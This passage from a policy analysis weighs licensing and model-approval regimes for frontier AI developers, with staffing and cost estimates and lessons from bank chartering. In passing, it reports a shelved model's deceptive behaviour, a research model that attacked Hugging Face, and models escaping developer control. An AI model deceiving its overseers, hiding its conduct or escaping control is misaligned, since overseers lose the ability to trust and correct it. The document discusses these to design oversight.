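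But OpenAI still plans to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and correct the behavior with more training (Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). Refusing to approve one version would not have stopped that work. A supervisory office could have asked whether employees were still using the shelved model, and whether the new training made it more honest or only better at hiding what it had done. Engadget also reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A license could require such oversight without a lawsuit.

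### Three combined designs

No single regime would have been enough for all four events. A legislature could combine firm licensing and model approval by licensing developers and briefly reviewing each model, by approving each model and inspecting the developer once a year, or by licensing developers and fully reviewing only models above a danger threshold.

Their costs depend on how many models there are and how long a review takes. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year and update their models weekly. A full review takes 12 people eight weeks, and a short one takes six people two weeks. Each person works 46 weeks a year. The licensing office needs the 180 staff estimated earlier, while an approval agency that only inspects firms once a year needs 30 people for legal work, security and administration.

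| Design | Staff | Wait before release | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| License with a short review of every major model | About 186 | Two weeks | A short test may miss a new kind of danger |
| Approval of every major model, with yearly inspection of the firm | About 96 | Eight weeks, or two for an important update | Research and internal use between inspections |
| License with full review above a danger threshold | About 190 | Eight weeks for the most dangerous models, little for others | Dangers that the threshold does not measure |

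The approval design assumes that one update in ten is important enough for a short review and that ten people spend six weeks inspecting each firm. If every weekly update needed a short review, the agency would need about 170 people, and each update would still be under review when the next two were ready. The last design assumes that four of the 24 major models cross the threshold each year and that three people spend a week screening each of the 24 while the developer finishes its own tests.

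At $500,000 per person, the three designs would cost about $93 million, $48 million and $95 million a year. The two licensing designs would each cost about as much as the $100 million a year that Congress considered in June for the Commerce Department's AI testing center (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

Delay could cost developers far more than the review itself. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, an eight-week wait would cost about $1.5 billion in revenue, compared with about $1 million for the review. Developers could shorten the wait by letting reviewers start before the developers' own tests were finished. Model approval with yearly inspection is therefore the cheapest design for the government and probably the most expensive for the industry. A yearly inspection might also have missed the Hugging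 Face attack, since March would have been too early to catch it and August too late.

Full review of models above a danger threshold looks like the best approach for companies already at the frontier, provided legislators choose the threshold carefully. The threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is meant for halting models and would be too high for deciding which ones to review. Like the FRONTIER Act's, it requires a danger of dozens of casualties or $1 billion in damage, and counts only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on that scale.

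It would be better to start a review when neither the developer nor the office can rule out a dangerous capability. Astra's review would then have begun on 7 August and ended around 2 October, a month after its actual release. The office should run its own screening tests, because a developer that alone decides whether its model is dangerous has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, the same one Ball and Ramakrishnan identified.

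The trigger should also apply before a model gets wide internal use. Otherwise, a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face would again go unreviewed. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would take a smaller step by adding disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

None of this applies to a company too small to need a license. Congress would need a separate rule that anyone whose model reaches the danger threshold must submit it for review, however little it cost to train. The rule would be hard to enforce against a company that had not tested its model or had already published the weights. Cloud providers and licensed developers could help by reporting customers who seem to be copying a frontier model, but they would not detect a company that trained on its own chips.

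## Effects on new entrants and incumbents

A company that holds a license benefits if others find it hard to get one. Zaring describes two schools of thought about licensing in general. Public-interest theorists think licenses keep dangerous work in qualified hands. Public-choice theorists think they mainly help existing firms keep out competitors and charge more, and the economist Milton Friedman wanted to abolish them even for doctors. Zaring thinks licenses often serve a public purpose but are open to abuse. An AI license could keep out careless newcomers, along with careful ones that would have taken customers from OpenAI or Anthropic.

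### How a license protects existing firms

Suppose a license costs every holder $50 million a year in compliance staff, outside tests and fees. That is 5% of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion a year, but 0.5% for one that spends $10 billion. The larger developer may even profit from licensing. If a new competitor would cost it $500 million a year, the license is worth its price if it has a better than 10% chance of keeping that competitor out. Some conditions would cost a newcomer far more than $50 million. The wind-down trust proposed for Lab L came to $1.7 billion, more than the smaller developer's yearly budget, and insurance would add to that.

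Waiting for a license can cost a developer more than complying with the rules. Among the recent charters Zaring examined, the OCC took an average of 189 days to approve a national bank and 128 days to approve a trust bank. A new AI developer already spending $1 billion a year on researchers and rented chips would spend about $518 million during a 189-day wait. It could put off hiring, but then the licensing office would have no staff or security to examine. Existing developers would avoid the wait if Congress gave them temporary permits.

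A licensing backlog also favors the firms approved first. PYMNTS's *OCC Charter Backlog Could Leave Late FinTech Applicants Behind* describes early approvals as a "competitive moat," because companies with charters can win customers while an understaffed OCC works through the other applications.

Officials' discretion adds another risk. In 2021 the OCC conditionally approved a trust charter for Protego, a cryptocurrency company. According to a magazine article that Zaring quotes, Protego spent $80 million pursuing the charter and later told the agency it had met every requirement. The OCC then refused final approval on a technicality it had never mentioned. Such surprises should be rarer when an agency follows precedent, but Zaring's evidence that the OCC does so comes only from approvals, and a new AI office would have no precedents to follow.

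Existing developers would also influence the standards, because they employ most of the experts. If officials based the standards on those companies' practices, a newcomer might have to copy the committees and departments of a much larger firm.

Customers may treat a license as an official mark of trust. A hospital might insist on a licensed developer even if a smaller company could lawfully supply a safe model without a license. PYMNTS expects some financial companies to work through an existing bank instead of waiting for their own charter. An AI startup might likewise give up training its own model and build on OpenAI's.

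### New banks since 2008

The number of new American banks collapsed after the financial crisis, when regulation became stricter. An average of more than 130 opened each year from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in total from 2010 to 2015, according to *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014). Critics blamed the new rules, but interest rates had also fallen almost to zero. Low rates hurt new banks more than old ones because new banks have no earlier loans that still pay higher rates.

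Adams and Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, modeled the opening of new banks in each county using interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. They then varied the economy and the post-crisis environment separately in the model.

| Economic conditions | Changes around 2010, including regulation | New banks predicted | Fall from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | No | 136 | – |
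| 2013 | No | 34 | 75% |
| 2006 | Yes | 9 | 94% |

The two falls add up to more than 100% because either problem alone would have stopped many of the same banks. The last row covers regulation and anything else that changed at about that time, such as investors' fear of risk. Adams and Gramlich therefore conclude that weak demand and low interest rates would have caused at least 75% of the decline even without new rules, but that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from 0% to 93% of it.

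Few new banks opened even after interest rates recovered. Only nine opened in 2023, when the Federal Reserve's main rate passed 5%, according to Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026) in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*. They attribute most of the decline to technology, because a large bank can now serve a distant town online, which leaves less room for a new local one. In their model, a substantial cut in opening capital would have produced about seven more banks in 2023, and a similar cut in general regulation about four. The article gives two different totals for both cuts together, 13 and "five to six," but both are far below the average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006.

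Their evidence on the causes is weaker than their evidence of the decline. They measure regulation by counting pages in the *Federal Register*, which covers the whole economy. They measure technology by investment in computers and software, which has grown for decades and so could reflect other long-term changes.

Applications for national bank charters have risen sharply since the OCC began encouraging them. The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026) lists 48 applications from 2011 to 2024, 18 in 2025, and 22 in 2026 by 5 August. At that pace, the OCC would receive about 37 in 2026, within the range of 32 to 57 a year from 2002 to 2008. These figures exclude state-chartered banks. Sanneh's *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back* (2026) reports that even sharp deregulation is unlikely to return applications to their pre-crisis level.

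The OCC's encouragement may not explain the whole rise, because a new federal law has also increased demand for charters. From 18 January 2027, companies that issue payment stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value) will generally need approval under that law, according to The Block's *MoonPay applies for national trust bank charter to expand stablecoin services* (2026). Several recent applicants are in that business.

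Compliance costs would probably deter AI developers less than they deter new banks. New banks in Adams and Gramlich's data had average assets of about $33 million in their first year, so a small compliance department could take up much of their income. A company that crossed a $1 billion spending threshold could afford such a department. The banking evidence on delay and regulators' discretion is more worrying, because either can stop a company of any size.

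### Who wants AI licensing, and why

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, argues against AI licenses in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). His agency oversaw more than three million radio-frequency licenses. In his experience, the licenses made their holders rich, and broadcasters used the resulting political power to weaken duties such as fairness. He would instead set standards for everyone who offers AI and create an agency to enforce them, without giving large companies what he calls a "golden ticket."

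Radio is a special case because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so the government has to turn away qualified applicants. An AI office could license every company that met its standard, and the statute should forbid it from limiting how many it licenses. This would not address Wheeler's other worry, that licensed companies would become powerful enough to weaken the standard.

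Wheeler also predicts "pirate AI." People could avoid the license by adapting free models, much as pirate broadcasters use a laptop and a cheap transmitter. If this were easy, the license would protect existing firms less than he fears. But it could still keep competitors from building frontier models while failing to control weaker ones.

Developers' positions have depended on the proposal.

| Company | Position | What it could gain |
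|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Called for licenses in 2023; opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and said Congress should set the rules | Fewer new competitors; one national rule instead of many state ones |
| Microsoft | Supported licenses in 2023 for powerful models and the data centers that run them | More business for its own data centers |
| Anthropic | Said the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs; endorsed SB 53 in 2025; drafted a federal bill in 2026 | Competitors would have to match practices it already follows |
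| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Freedom to publish model weights without permission |

Supporters of licensing did not always support other rules. A month after Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to keep general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed an earlier draft from the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. No leading developer appears to have asked the government to vet its own executives.

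A rule can be good even if a company supporting it would benefit. Anthropic would gain if its competitors had to adopt its safety practices, but the public might gain too. A developer's support is better evidence that a rule is good when the rule would also restrict that developer, for example by letting officials stop its most profitable release.

Supporters of licensing reply that small companies cannot reach the frontier anyway. A license would cover only a handful of companies, and a company that can spend $1 billion on research can usually find another $50 million. This argument is convincing for companies already at the frontier, but less so for one about to reach it. A developer spending $980 million would have to buy a $50 million license to add $20 million of research, so it might stop growing just below the threshold. If frontier training becomes much cheaper, as DeepSeek's costs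 suggest it could, the license might become one of the largest remaining barriers to entry.

### Keeping the frontier open to newcomers

A high spending threshold spares small companies the expense of a license but leaves them unsupervised. Suppose six developers spend more than $1 billion a year, and each has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Another 40 companies spend less, and each has a 0.05% chance. If a $50 million license halves each company's risk, licensing the six large developers prevents $3 billion of expected harm a year for $300 million. Licensing the other 40 prevents $1 billion but costs $2 billion, so the high threshold makes sense.

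But if each small company had a 0.2% chance of causing the disaster, licensing all 40 would prevent $4 billion of expected harm and be well worth the cost. Nobody knows the real probability, and it could rise quickly.

A graduated license would depend less on guessing the right spending threshold. Small developers could get a $10 million version that covered security, incident reports and the vetting of a few executives, but not year-round supervision. Even if this reduced their risk by only a quarter, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm at a total cost of $400 million. Requirements could then increase in steps as a company spent more, so that one more dollar of spending would not trigger a $50 million bill.

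Licenses can also be narrower. Zaring recommends "skinny charters" for companies that want to do only part of a bank's business, such as processing payments, because these charters would increase competition. The OCC already charters trust banks with limited powers. The stablecoin issuer Circle received final approval for such a bank in July 2026, and the payments company Block has applied for one that would neither take deposits nor make loans, according to PYMNTS's *Dave Seeks Permission to Become a National Bank* (2026). Similarly, if a company only sells access to another developer's model, an AI office could leave the conditions on training out of its license.

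Existing firms may fight such licenses. On 2 October, an association of community banks sued the OCC over its new rule on trust charters, arguing that cryptocurrency companies would gain an unfair advantage by avoiding the rules for insured banks (The Legal 500's *Community Banks File Suit Against OCC Over Bank Charters To Crypto Entities* (2026)). The banks have an interest in winning, but they could be right, since a narrower license may leave out a rule that protects the public. ABA Banking Journal reports that Comptroller Jonathan Gould has defended the new charters by saying, "My job is not about incumbent protection."

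Provisional licenses would shorten the wait. Britain has let new banks open with restrictions while they finish building their systems. Monzo, an online bank, received a restricted license in August 2016 and a full one in April 2017. In August 2026 the FDIC announced a similar process for deposit insurance. The agency aims to give qualified applicants a contingent authorization within 120 days that lists everything they must do before opening, and a final decision within the next 12 months (Skadden, *Bank Charter Update*, 2026).

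An AI office could use those 120 days to vet a newcomer's leaders and plans, then let it train models below a stated size while examiners checked its security. For the developer spending $1 billion a year, waiting 120 days instead of 189 would save about $189 million. The office should be able to add conditions later only if it learns something new about safety. Otherwise, a newcomer could spend as much as Protego did and still be refused for a reason nobody had mentioned.

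Returning incomplete applications, as the OCC does, saves staff time. But if the deadline for a decision is counted only from the date an application is complete, an overworked licensing office could easily evade it by finding fault with the paperwork. The office should have to list everything missing from an application within, say, 15 days.

The FDIC has proposed automatically approving certain small bank mergers unless it asks for more information within 21 days (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, in *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*). Automatic approval would be reckless for frontier AI, because a company could be licensed during a backlog without anyone having examined it. If the office misses a deadline, the applicant should instead be able to ask a court to order a decision.

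Published criteria would help newcomers if they described results, such as resisting a skilled criminal group for several months, instead of requiring the departments that large developers happen to have. Fees that rise with size would also help, but less, because a small developer would still have to pay for its own compliance staff and tests. If five developers spent $10 billion each, a sixth spent $1 billion, and the office cost $90 million a year, equal fees would be $15 million per developer. Fees proportional to spending would be about $1.8 million for the smallest developer and $17.6 million for each of the others.

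The statute could also give the office a duty to promote competition. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has had one since 2014, but it ranks below the duty to keep banks safe. That order is sensible, because an office eager to license newcomers could approve weak ones. Jones and colleagues note that new banks are more likely to fail in their early years, and that regulators should weigh this before relaxing capital rules. An AI office could meet the duty partly by reporting each year how long newcomers and existing developers waited and how many of each it refused.

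These safeguards would not help a newcomer that could not find an assessor. Suppose the government has licensed two of the verification organizations that the FRONTIER Act requires, each with enough specialists to assess three developers. Six existing developers would use all of that capacity, so a seventh that grew into the top tier could not get the assessment it needed, however safe it was. A developer could also sign long contracts to keep assessors away from its competitors.

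Conflict-of-interest rules would further narrow the choice of assessors, since an organization that had helped a company design its safety tests should not judge them. The office could reserve some assessors' time for newcomers and send its own examiners if no assessors were available. It could also end the shortage by licensing less qualified assessors, but their reports would be less reliable.
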